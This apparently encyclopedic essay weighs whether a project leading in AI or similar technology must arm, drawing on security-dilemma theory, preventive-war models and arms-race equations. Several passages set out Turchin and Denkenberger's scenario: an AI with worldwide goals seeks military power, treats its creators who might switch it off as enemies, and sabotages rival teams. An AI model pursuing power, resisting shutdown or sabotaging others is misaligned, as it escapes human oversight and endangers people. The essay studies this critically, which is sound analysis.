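# Arms races and armed self-protection among rival holders of transformative technology

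## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

A transformative technology is one whose sole possession could change who holds power over whom. The atomic bomb was one in 1945, when only the United States had it, and some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become another. Writers on AI safety and international relations have asked how others would respond to the organisation that gets there first. One answer is that rivals, governments and a frightened public will try to stop the project or seize it, so whoever leads in such a technology will need weapons.

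Turchin and Denkenberger make this claim about AI at length in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, a 2019 book chapter. They write mostly about the AI system itself, arguing that a system whose goals cover the whole Earth will need power over its actual and possible rivals, and will build whatever instruments it needs to win that power. They also think that people who owned an AI that did exactly what they wanted would probably still turn it to military use. They regret this, and end the chapter by looking for peaceful alternatives. So the claim can be a forecast (leaders will arm) or advice (leaders ought to arm), and evidence for the forecast gives little support to the advice.

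As advice to the people who run a project, whether a company or a branch of the state, the claim has two parts: that somebody will attack, and that weapons will leave the project safer even after everyone else has reacted to them. A person can believe the first part without believing the second.

### Who might attack

Rival projects lose most directly when somebody else finishes first. They have expertise but usually no soldiers, so they can steal designs, corrupt software, or rush their own system into service before it is ready. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI using similar tactics against competing teams, such as erasing hard drives, slipping errors into code, and telephoning researchers late at night to frighten them.

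States have more resources and a different motive. A government with no interest in the commercial prize may still fear that another country, or a company there, could dictate to it. Turchin and Denkenberger think that a project that looked likely to succeed could draw cyber-attacks or even nuclear strikes from a rival state, and that private ownership would not protect it. The project's own government is also a threat because it can take over the work, as the US government did with atomic research at the start of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. A company that used armed men to resist its own government's officers would be in rebellion.

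Developers may also face violence from the public. In his 2008 conference paper *The Artilect War*, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis forecast that humanity would split over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than people. He expected opponents to assassinate the heads of AI companies and to burn and sabotage robot factories, and he expected the builders to respond with "their own weapons and military". Audiences at his talks usually divided between 60/40 and 40/60 on the question. He also forecast a war with billions of dead, but that forecast rests largely on extrapolating from the death tolls of three earlier conflicts and deserves little weight. His forecast of arson and murder is easier to take seriously because it can be tested against the history of earlier machinery.

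These dangers require different weapons. A night watchman may stop an arsonist but not a missile. The threat of a counter-strike may deter a government, which has cities to lose, but it will do little to deter a lone attacker whom nobody can identify beforehand.

### What "arming" can mean

Turchin and Denkenberger define militarisation as the creation of instruments that can kill an opponent or "change his will without negotiations", together with the strategy for using them. This very broad definition groups together things with quite different effects on other people.

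Protecting a site is the mildest form of armed self-protection. During the Second World War, the US Army fenced and guarded Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The guards could stop intruders and threatened nobody who stayed away. But they did not prevent Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the laboratory, from passing its secrets to the Soviet Union.

Being able to retaliate means being able to hurt an attacker afterwards. Nuclear-armed states rely on a second-strike capability, which means forces that would survive a first attack and could still hit back. Missile submarines are the usual example, since they can make an attack on a city ruinous for the attacker even though they cannot shield the city. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising a podcast interview on nuclear deterrence, treats such forces as the ultimate check on power gained through AI, because even a state with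 a massive lead in AI cannot fully impose its will on an adversary that can answer with a devastating nuclear strike. If a state can only retaliate, its rivals live under a threat but can stay safe by not attacking.

The ability to disarm others removes that way out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts worry advanced AI could find and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that lets nothing through. A state that saw this coming would expect to lose its power to retaliate, and would have a reason to act before then. A missile shield only protects when taken alone, but if its owner can also strike first, it stops whatever the victim has left to fire back. Whether a weapon looks defensive is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the other side's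 choices, which is what matters.

An attacker would need to be almost certain that a disarming strike would work, but Rodriguez points out that nobody can rehearse one against the real target. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of such a strike may do harm even if it is unfounded, since it could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

### Ideas from the study of war

John Herz, a German-born scholar of international relations, coined the term *security dilemma* in 1950 for a situation in which one side's efforts to protect itself make the other side less safe. The historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament at about the same time. No world government protects states from one another, and no state can be sure of another's intentions, so each has to judge its neighbours partly by their weapons. In the 1950s the United States built long-range bombers to deter a Soviet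 attack. A Soviet planner could not tell from the bombers whether the United States meant to retaliate or to strike first. The cautious response was to build more Soviet weapons, which then alarmed Washington. Both sides can end up more heavily armed than either wished, even though neither wants to attack. The dilemma does not explain every conflict, because some states, such as Nazi Germany in the 1930s, really are aggressive.

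The severity of the security dilemma depends on the *offence–defence balance*, meaning whether existing weapons make it easier and cheaper to attack or to defend. If defence is easy, a state can make itself safe without frightening others much, but if attack is easy, waiting is dangerous. Beliefs about the balance can matter as much as the facts. Before 1914 many European strategists thought that the attacker would have the advantage, and the trench warfare on the Western Front proved them wrong only after the war had begun. The political scientist Robert Jervis later combined the balance with the question of whether states can tell offensive from defensive arms, and described four possible worlds that differ in how dangerous they are. Some realists object that the balance is too vague a concept to explain much, because most weapons can be used for both attack and defence.

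A *pre-emptive* attack is one that a state makes because it believes the other side is about to strike. In June 1967, with Egyptian forces massed in Sinai, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Israeli leaders justified the attack as pre-emptive, though historians still disagree about how close Egypt was to attacking. A *preventive* attack is one that a state makes because it fears the balance of power will be worse for it later. In 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. No Iraqi attack was imminent, but Israel feared that Iraq would have a nuclear bomb some years later.

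Pre-emption and prevention are easy to confuse. Turchin and Denkenberger write of a "preemptive strike" by the side that is falling behind in AI, and de Garis of a "first strike" by people who dare not wait until the machines exist, but both are describing prevention. The difference matters for a leading project because it can reduce the risk of pre-emption by not looking as if it is about to attack. That is not enough to avert a preventive attack, which the project's own progress provokes.

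Why can the leader not just promise to behave? Here the *commitment problem* comes in, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995 as one of the ways in which rational states can end up at war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each of them, and a war would cost each side 10. Today the state that is falling behind would win with a probability of 60%. War is therefore worth

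0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

to the declining state and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the rising one. Any bargain that gives the declining state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting. Now let the rising state finish a new weapon, so that the other's chance of victory drops to 10%. War is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to the declining state, and the rising state can offer it next to nothing. The rising state may promise today, quite sincerely, to hand over 60 tomorrow. Nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong. If the declining state sees this, it does better to fight now for 50 than to wait for 0.

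German generals reasoned in roughly this way in 1914, when they expected Russian rearmament to put victory out of reach within about three years. A leading AI project would be in the rising state's position if it promised never to use its system to dominate anyone. The trap may not be permanent. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might itself help countries make binding commitments or monitor arms control agreements. However, that help would have to arrive before the shift in power.

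The term *decisive strategic advantage* describes the size of that shift. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The nearest historical case is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it is not a very good one, because the Soviet Union did not submit and soon had its own bomb. Analysts disagree about whether AI could give its holder a more decisive advantage. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat an attempt to neutralise nuclear forces, even one by a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

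A company, rather than a state, could hold such a lead. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *Could a company overpower nations* raises the possibility that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* lists weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence among the abilities that a few executives or officials might control. For anyone who takes this seriously, who would protect everyone else from the leading project is a more important question than how to protect that project.

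### Why AI has revived the question

A technology such as AI can change who is able to threaten whom without being a weapon itself. A paper from OpenAI gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude. Its makers had commercial navigation in mind, but it soon let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. General-purpose technology aggravates the security dilemma. A rival that sees a large data centre cannot easily tell whether its owner is preparing to sell software or to break into foreign networks, and the owner may not have decided.

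Unlike the chronometer, AI might speed up its own development. Researchers already use AI systems to write code and to help train other AI systems. If better AI does this work better, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, and the gains might spread from software to chip design and manufacture. An *intelligence explosion* is very fast progress driven in this way. It would leave rivals little time to respond, and it could turn a lead of a few months into a commanding one. But the lead may not grow. Turchin and Denkenberger contrast Bostrom's expectation that the gap between the first project and the next will widen with an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that returns to intelligence may diminish. In that case, the followers would catch up and several systems of similar strength would appear.

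Informed people differ enormously over how much of this will happen. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that runs a podcast, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra said that in the early 2030s AI would probably outdo the best human experts at any task done remotely on a computer. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that views on AI's peak effect on economic growth range from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of 1,000% a year or more. For the argument about weapons, this spread matters more than any single forecast. A government that expects growth at the low end has no reason to bomb anybody's data centre, but one that expects the high end might think it has strong reasons to, and neither can be sure which forecast is right.

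Politicians and company heads speak of a race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump from September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But according to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination.

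It is also doubtful that both the United States and China are racing. Rendall and colleagues find little evidence in China's public statements or conduct that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the two were in a race. They fear that talk of a race could start one, if Beijing comes to believe that the United States is racing and concludes that it must do the same. That would be a security dilemma, though one that has involved very little hardware so far.

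These ideas have led to four positions on arming. The first is that a leading project must arm because its enemies will attack whether or not it has weapons. Critics who cite the security dilemma reply that weapons tend to provoke the attack they were meant to prevent. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for deterrence among states, would keep every project vulnerable to sabotage so that governments could deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to wreck it. People who fear an armed company at least as much as an undefended one hold that only states, acting under law, should have the weapons.

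## The case that a leading project must arm

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different purposes would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims help with almost any purpose. For example, a system can't finish its task if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to protect itself whatever the task is. Bostrom later listed these aims: self-preservation, keeping one's goals from changing, becoming more intelligent, inventing better technology and acquiring resources. Turchin and Denkenberger think military power belongs on the list too.

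### From wide goals to weapons

The argument starts from an AI system whose goals have no limit in space or time, or at least cover the whole surface of the Earth. Some people, states and other AI systems will have conflicting plans and will resist. To succeed, the system needs ways to defeat or deter them, so acquiring those means becomes a subgoal. Weapons may be worth having even if nobody ever fires them, because they improve their holder's bargaining position.

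The same argument applies to an AI with a benevolent final goal. An AI meant to protect everyone from dangerous AI systems would have to be able to reach even people whose governments did not want its protection. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this with Soviet communism, whose declared aim was to improve workers' lives. Soviet leaders came to believe that the system had to spread, built an enormous military, and helped to ruin the economy those workers depended on.

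The argument depends on the chapter's very broad definition of militarisation, under which a weapon need not kill anyone. Yampolskiy had objected that an AI would be unlikely to build military infrastructure, because people would notice it. He expected it to seize existing nuclear weapons or make something small, perhaps biological. Under the chapter's definition, either would still count as militarisation. So would using a swarm of tiny machines to disable a country's warheads without hurting anyone, which the country would surely treat as an act of war. This breadth makes the claim easier to defend but less informative, because almost any ambitious actor wants some means of overcoming opposition. The argument from goals does not settle whether such an actor needs missiles, or even guards.

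Turchin and Denkenberger write mainly about the AI system's drive to arm, but they extend it to the system's owners with a separate argument based on a guess about who those owners will be. Cautious people may hold back from launching a dangerous technology, so whoever launches it first is probably fond of risk and hungry for power, and may be overconfident after earlier successes. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that this selection effect requires many capable teams, most of which decline to go ahead. This argument is much weaker than the one about goals because it depends on the character of a few individuals.

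### Rivals, speed and the pull of national defence

Turchin and Denkenberger list the enemies that an AI with worldwide goals would face: its own creators (who might turn it off), nation states, other teams working on AI, and any other existing advanced AI systems. They add enemies that do not exist yet, such as a future competitor or even an alien civilisation. If a project's owners and its AI want the same thing, the AI need not treat its creators as enemies. But the hypothetical enemies would remain after any victory, so an AI that prepared for every possible opponent might never disarm or pursue its original purpose.

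The number of real rivals depends on the speed of the *take-off*, the climb from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that if 1,000 teams were due to succeed at random moments within one year, the typical gap between the first and the second would be about eight hours, though they admit that most AI teams were not trying to build general intelligence at all. An eight-hour lead is enough if the first system needs only minutes to become unbeatable, but if it needs months, other teams will have built their own systems by then.

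A slower take-off means more rivals of similar strength and probably more destructive arms. An AI far ahead of everyone might win with small, precise interventions that kill nobody. One only slightly ahead and short of time would tend to choose simpler, more brutal methods because they take less planning. The competitors might gather into two blocs, as voters and smaller parties often do in two-party systems, and settle into a cold war with a constant risk of accidents.

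The chapter argues that a superintelligence might foresee all this and still not hold back, since foresight did not prevent the nuclear arms race. Scientists from the Manhattan Project warned in 1945 that the world would build enough weapons to destroy itself, and governments went ahead. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because those scientists did not control the weapons. But it does show that several parties can end up with an outcome that informed people have predicted.

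Armed forces are also likely to seek out AI projects. They already use AI in drones, and Turchin and Denkenberger expect them to hand over logistics, targeting and strategic planning as the technology improves. Militaries have rarely paid for fundamental research, but they have spent heavily on promising results, as they did with rockets, computers and nuclear physics in the 1940s. An AI project that works with its owners should also progress faster than one that has to work against them, and the owners most eager to help an AI gain power in the outside world are likely to be soldiers or people who think like soldiers. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore expect AI projects and national defence to merge. They think this is bad, because an AI with military training will be better at violence than at negotiation and may come to prefer violence.

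If Turchin and Denkenberger are right that a private project will merge with the state, it has little reason to buy its own weapons, since the state will supply them. It would also have trouble arming in the open. They think that a publicly declared attempt to build a system able to take over the world would be illegal at home and would look like a military provocation abroad. A court might class self-improving AI as a cyber-weapon or a sophisticated computer virus, although the laws they had in mind forbid spreading a virus, not writing one. The public would probably oppose the project too. They give the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, which at the time left any plan to build a benevolent AI out of its public agenda. Leaders who understood these dangers might work in secret, but their weapons could not deter rivals who didn't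 know about them.

### The version for states

The claim is more persuasive when it is about states, which can own weapons legally. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made an early case of this kind for nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. A country that had them could quickly produce huge numbers of weapons. Drexler doubted that anybody could suppress the technology everywhere, so he wanted the "leading force" in its development to be trustworthy, by which he meant the democracies. That force would use its lead to build "active shields", defensive systems somewhat like an immune system, that would find and destroy hostile replicating machines. He wanted engineers to build constraints into the shields so that nobody could use them to attack.

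Drexler's plan depends heavily on that last condition, because a shield that its owner could turn into a weapon would frighten everyone outside it. *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from a later book that Drexler wrote with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, describes a scenario in which Japan leads in nanotechnology, Europe watches with hostility and the United States hurries to catch up. Military strategists on all sides play out imaginary nanotechnology wars and are shaken by the results.

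Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage extends the argument beyond any one machine, because a state whose rival gains such a lead may have no later chance to recover. Turchin and Denkenberger read Bostrom as implying that whoever first gets human-level general AI must use it to take over the world, because otherwise somebody else will. This is a much stronger claim than that such a lead is possible, since a state could hold a commanding lead and use it only to stop others from attacking.

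Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, makes the most detailed recent version of this case in Situational Awareness (2024), arguing that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence before China does. He uses the 1991 Gulf War as his model of what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had prepared its defences. The American-led coalition, which he credits with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

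In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligent researchers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead is worth at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would match the technological gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. If AI improved very suddenly, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough. He also expects the advantage to defeat nuclear deterrence, because tiny drones could sabotage warheads and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

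He also wants a long lead for safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control, but a country only two months ahead would not dare. He dismisses a treaty as unstable, because each party would fear that another might break out of it and win within months. He would rather the democracies get ahead first and then impose rules on everyone else, as he thinks the United States did with nuclear weapons.

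The Gulf War is weak evidence for this argument. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and coalition aircraft had bombed its army for more than five weeks before the ground war began. The coalition's lead also consisted of working weapons and trained crews, whereas a lead in AI research is only knowledge until someone builds the factories to turn it into weapons. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build them quickly, and he may be right, but construction would still take months or years, during which a rival could see the buildup.

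### Why a rival might attack first

A rival in that position has a reason to attack even if it expects the leader to leave it alone later. Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is strong, whether or not it also fears a future attack.

The reasoning can be put into a simple formula. Suppose that the leader and the rival are in dispute over something that yields a benefit worth 1 in the present period and W in all later periods together. If each period counts for 90% of the one before it, then W = 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. The rival would win a war now with probability q. Once the leader has finished its project, the rival's chance falls to q′. War costs the rival d whenever it happens, and the winner keeps the whole benefit from then on. For the rival, attacking now is worth

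(1 + W)q − d.

If the rival waits, the leader can try to buy it off. It can hand over the entire present benefit, which is worth 1. The commitment problem arises in the later periods. As Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains, a state cannot credibly promise to keep less for itself than it could secure by fighting. Once the leader is strong, it will offer the rival only enough to make war not worth the rival's while. A later war would be worth Wq′ − d to the rival, and if that is negative the leader need offer nothing. So waiting is worth at most 1 + max(0, Wq′ − d), and attack pays when

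(1 + W)q − d > 1 + max(0, Wq′ − d).

This is a slightly simpler form of Fearon's condition for preventive war. For example, if W = 9, attacking is worth 5 − d to a rival that has an even chance today (q = 0.5) and expects its chance to drop to q′ = 0.1. If d is 0.9 or more, waiting is worth 1, so attacking is better if d is below 4. If d is less than 0.9, waiting is worth 1.9 − d, which is less than 5 − d. Attacking is therefore better than waiting for any d below 4, which is four times the whole benefit of the present period.

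The condition is easier to interpret when rearranged:

(1 + W)q − 1 > the larger of d and Wq′.

In the example, the left side is 4. A leader that can retaliate raises d, and once d passes 4, the rival does better to wait, even though it expects to be weak. If d is above 9, even a rival that is certain to win does better to wait. Defences that already work reduce q. The left side drops to 2 when q = 0.3 and to zero when q = 0.1, at which point the rival gains nothing by attacking.

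Arms that will only be ready later have the opposite effect. Suppose the rival expects its chance of winning, q′, to slip from 0.5 to 0.45. Then Wq′ is 4.05, and the rival does better not to attack, however little war would hurt it. If the leader starts work on a weapon that will lower q′ to 0.4, the rival does better to attack for any d below 4. If the weapon will lower q′ to 0.1, a rival with d = 1 gains 3 by attacking, compared with 0.4 in the previous case. So arms deter an attack if they raise d, but make one more tempting if they only lower q′. The ability to disarm a nuclear power, which Aschenbrenner regards as the great prize, is the worst thing for a leader to be seen building unless it can already retaliate.

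According to Powell, whether a shift in power makes war worthwhile depends on how much of the disputed benefit fighting would destroy. If states are very patient, a rival facing a drop of 40 percentage points in its chance of winning gains by fighting if war would destroy less than about 29% of the benefit. Powell adds that a state may also fight because it concludes that deterring an opponent year after year will cost more than one attempt to remove the threat. A rival that expected to spend decades matching a superintelligent opponent's weapons might well reach that conclusion.

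The numbers are only illustrative. Nobody can observe q or q′, and a government that overestimates either will act on its error. Fearon himself thinks fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but was not enough to cause it. The formula also assumes that the rival sees the weapon coming and that the leader builds it anyway. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro object that a leader who expected an attack would not start building, so if rivals could observe every military investment, the threat of war would prevent both the investment and the war. Preventive war therefore needs uncertainty, and a state that wants to upset the balance has good reason to keep its work secret or ambiguous. This fits AI well, because a satellite photograph of a data centre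 does not show how capable the programs inside it are.

### Weak points in the argument

The first step, about goals, covers fewer cases than it seems to. Turchin and Denkenberger limit it to AI systems that seek their own long-term survival or have goals of very wide scope. They say an AI with no wish to dominate would probably affect events too little to matter. But a system that designed medicines on request could change the world without wanting to control anything. Worldwide goals also don't always create enemies. The campaign to eradicate smallpox had to reach every country, and both the United States and the Soviet Union supported it during the Cold War.

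Proponents of arming have a better reply, which is that competition will also put pressure on systems with modest goals. Whatever its final goals, a system must act for a while as though its only goal were victory, or it will lose to a rival that does. But this assumes that the rivals are already at war, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Companies compete hard without shooting at each other, mostly because courts and police would punish them if they did.

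A leader might also avoid the need for force by sharing its gains. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage at more than 50%, though it gives no calculation. The post still considers war avoidable in principle, because other countries would much prefer a share of the resulting wealth to a nuclear war. But they would have to believe that the leader would keep sharing once nobody could force it to. The post suggests better lie detection, so that leaders could prove they meant to keep a treaty, and AI systems that refuse to help their own country overpower others. Nobody has yet shown that either would convince a hostile government. Turchin and Denkenberger raise a similar doubt about AI systems showing each other their source code to prove good intentions,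 since the code could be fake.

Fearon suggests a remedy that does not depend on trust, in which the rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this by letting their neighbours take territory to match their own gains. In the worked example, the leader would have to share enough to keep the rival's chance of winning above 4/9, or roughly 44%. With AI, that might mean sharing chips or access to the most capable systems. Klaus Fuchs, the Los Alamos spy, did something similar without permission, and Turchin and Denkenberger mention that he and others hoped to make the world more balanced. But a leader that shares this much gives up most of its lead, including the safety margin that Aschenbrenner wants. Anyone who believes the rival would misuse the technology will think this is too much to give up.

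Somebody else might also protect the leader. Fearon illustrates the problem between states with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who cannot trust each other because there is no effective sheriff. A company in a functioning state does have a sheriff, since it can call the police about an arsonist, and a foreign government that bombs its buildings has attacked the country they stand in. If that country has nuclear weapons, the company already benefits from a very high d without weapons of its own. Japan and South Korea are in a similar position, with advanced industries, dangerous neighbours and an American nuclear guarantee. Such protection is never certain, and the protector may want control of the project in return. It is also less useful against covert sabotage, where the victim may not know whom to punish. Still, because others can protect the leader,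 the risk of attack does not by itself show that the leader must have its own weapons.

A lead may also bring less power than expected. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the claim that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States could get one soon enough to justify the effort. The second is much harder to support. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but did not achieve its political aims in any of those wars. The inhabitants of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age technology and have violently driven off outsiders who tried to make contact, though Mateusz concedes that nobody has much to gain from subduing the island. The wars are better evidence, but they show how hard it is to govern a defeated country more than how hard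 it is to disarm one.

Doubt about whether the lead will be decisive weakens the case for arming. If it is not decisive, q′ does not fall very far, and a rival has less reason to risk a war. The leader then needs less protection and gains less from weapons. The argument should convince only those who expect an overwhelming lead, and they should also expect rivals to be most frightened.

### The alternatives that Turchin and Denkenberger propose

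Turchin and Denkenberger offer four ways to avoid a military AI. The simplest is not to build advanced AI at all, and to enforce that with global bans and restrictions. Another, which they take from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is an "AI nanny", a limited superintelligence under international control that would not improve itself. It would prevent dangerous AI systems from appearing and help with other problems. Both approaches need someone who can stop a project that refuses to comply. By the chapter's definition, an AI nanny with that power would be a military AI, even under international control.

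They also suggest creating thousands or millions of AI systems, so that none has an advantage over the rest, and associate this idea with OpenAI's original aims. This is hard to reconcile with their own forecast that many competing systems would divide into two armed camps. Their remaining proposal is to build AI systems that do not update their goals or invent new subgoals, and so never acquire the drive to arm. Any team could adopt this without waiting for a treaty, but the two authors point out that another team could gain an advantage by ignoring the restriction.

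## The case that arming brings on the attack it is meant to prevent

A team that ignores a restriction keeps its advantage only if the other teams don't react. Critics of arming expect them to react, often in ways that leave the first team worse off than before. Most later writers use the form of this argument that Jervis (1978) gave in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*.

Jervis starts with householders, who can protect themselves from burglars by barring their windows or moving to a safer district without alarming anyone else. States can rarely make themselves safer without threatening others. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their trade and colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, British leaders complained that it could only be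 a weapon against them. Jervis thinks they were right, but says they forgot that the British fleet had been able to cut off German trade all along.

The danger is greater when leaders don't realise that they frighten others. A government that thinks its peaceful intentions are obvious will conclude that only an aggressor could object to its weapons, and will treat a rival's protest as proof of guilt. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told senators that any country that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the biblical saying about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. An AI company that regards itself as the responsible one could easily make the same mistake.

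### The four worlds

Jervis described his four worlds roughly as follows.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm just as aggressors would, and waiting is risky | States still alarm one another, but each can become fairly safe without endangering the rest |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | Peaceful states can recognise one another, but an aggressor may still gain by attacking | Doubly safe: offensive arms give an aggressor away and bring it little |

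Where an AI project falls in this table depends partly on who is attacking whom. For now, attackers have the advantage against the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies cannot yet stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models, and that nobody can reliably prevent such a state from sabotaging a data centre or hitting it with missiles. It is much less clear who would have the advantage once the project finished its system, because that depends on whether Fearon is right that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces.

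Whether arming provokes an attack also depends on what outsiders can see. Guards and fences are clearly defensive. Tools for finding flaws in software are ambiguous, because people can use them to repair a network or break into one. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that other states could tell a project to build superintelligence from ordinary commercial AI, because it would need the very largest data centres. They concede that this would become harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or needed far less computing power. Even if outsiders could see everything at a site, they would not learn from it what the owners meant to do with the system.

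If AI gives its first owner a decisive advantage, the project belongs in the doubly dangerous world, where attack is easier than defence and offensive arms look like defensive ones. If progress is gradual and countermeasures work, the arms still look alike but defence is easier. In either case, protecting the site is the least alarming kind of arming, though it is not always harmless. Jervis points out that a state nobody can hurt has a secure base from which to exploit others.

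### A game with two players

Suppose two rivals, A and B, must each decide whether to arm without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome, with A's share first.

| | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability A assigns to B refraining. A expects a payoff of 4p if it refrains and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p if it arms. Refraining is better when 4p > 2 + p, which means p is above 2/3.

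This game is called a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. If one side refrains, the other does better by refraining too, getting 4 instead of 3. But if each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will refrain, both will arm and get 2.

If the reward for arming alone rises from 3 to 5, as it might if arming first gave a decisive advantage, arming is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any p. The game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to both being armed. Reassurance no longer helps, because even if A is certain that B will refrain, A gets 5 by arming and only 4 by refraining.

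People who disagree about arming disagree largely about T, the value of arming alone. Refraining is best when p is above 2/(6 − T), and that threshold reaches 1 when T is 4. People who want the leader to arm think T is above 4. Their critics think it is below 4, either because they doubt that a lead is so valuable or because they expect others to attack before the leader can benefit from it. Suppose that arming alone brings 5 if the rival tolerates it and −5 if the rival attacks first. A 20% chance of attack lowers T to 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, which makes the game a Stag Hunt again. So a critic can agree with Aschenbrenner about the size of the prize and still think that trying to win it is a mistake. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage want to lower T by making the attempt likely to fail. People who would leave weapons to states under law ask who receives the 5, because arming may enrich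 a company's owners and leave everyone else at their mercy.

Jervis thinks that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. If refraining alone brought −10 instead of 0 in the original game, p would have to exceed 12/13, or about 92%, for refraining to make sense. A state that can survive being cheated can risk waiting to see what its rival does. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while its advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. By the same reasoning, some American analysts around 1960 hoped that the Soviet Union would protect its missiles better, because a less vulnerable rival would have less reason to strike first.

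Leaders may also fail to consider mutual restraint at all. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum discusses what would happen if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did. It recommends building, but never mentions the possibility that neither side would build.

### Richardson's equations

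The game has only one round, whereas real rivals can respond to each other for years. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, described this process with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The term ky represents the first side's fear, which makes it build faster the more arms its rival has. The term −ax represents the cost of its own arms, which slows its building as that cost grows. The constant g represents grievance or ambition, which would make it arm even against an unarmed neighbour, while a negative g represents goodwill. The constants l, b and h correspond to k, a and g for the other side.

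If k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h = 10, and both sides begin with no arms, each at first builds at a rate of 10. When each has 10 units, fear and grievance each contribute 10 to the rate and cost subtracts 20, so both sides stop building.

If both sides become more fearful, so that k = l = 3, then at 10 units each, fear adds 30 and grievance 10, while cost still takes away only 20. Both are then building at a rate of 20, twice as fast as when they began. Their arms grow as 10(eᵗ − 1), which gives about 17 units each after one period, 64 after two and 191 after three. In general, the two sides eventually stop building up if ab is greater than kl, meaning cost restrains them more than fear drives them, and they race without limit if kl is greater than ab, as it is here.

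Even in the stable case, a side that arms out of ambition gains less than it might expect. If g rises to 20 and everything else stays the same, the first side ends up with 16.7 units and the second with 13.3. The first side has added 6.7 units, but its rival has added half as many in response, despite having no new grievance.

Goodwill does not guarantee safety when fear is strong. With k = l = 3 and g = h = −10, two sides that start with 8 units of arms each will disarm, but two that start with 12 each will race. This is a reason to avoid even the early stages of a build-up, because the same goodwill may not be enough once both sides have more arms.

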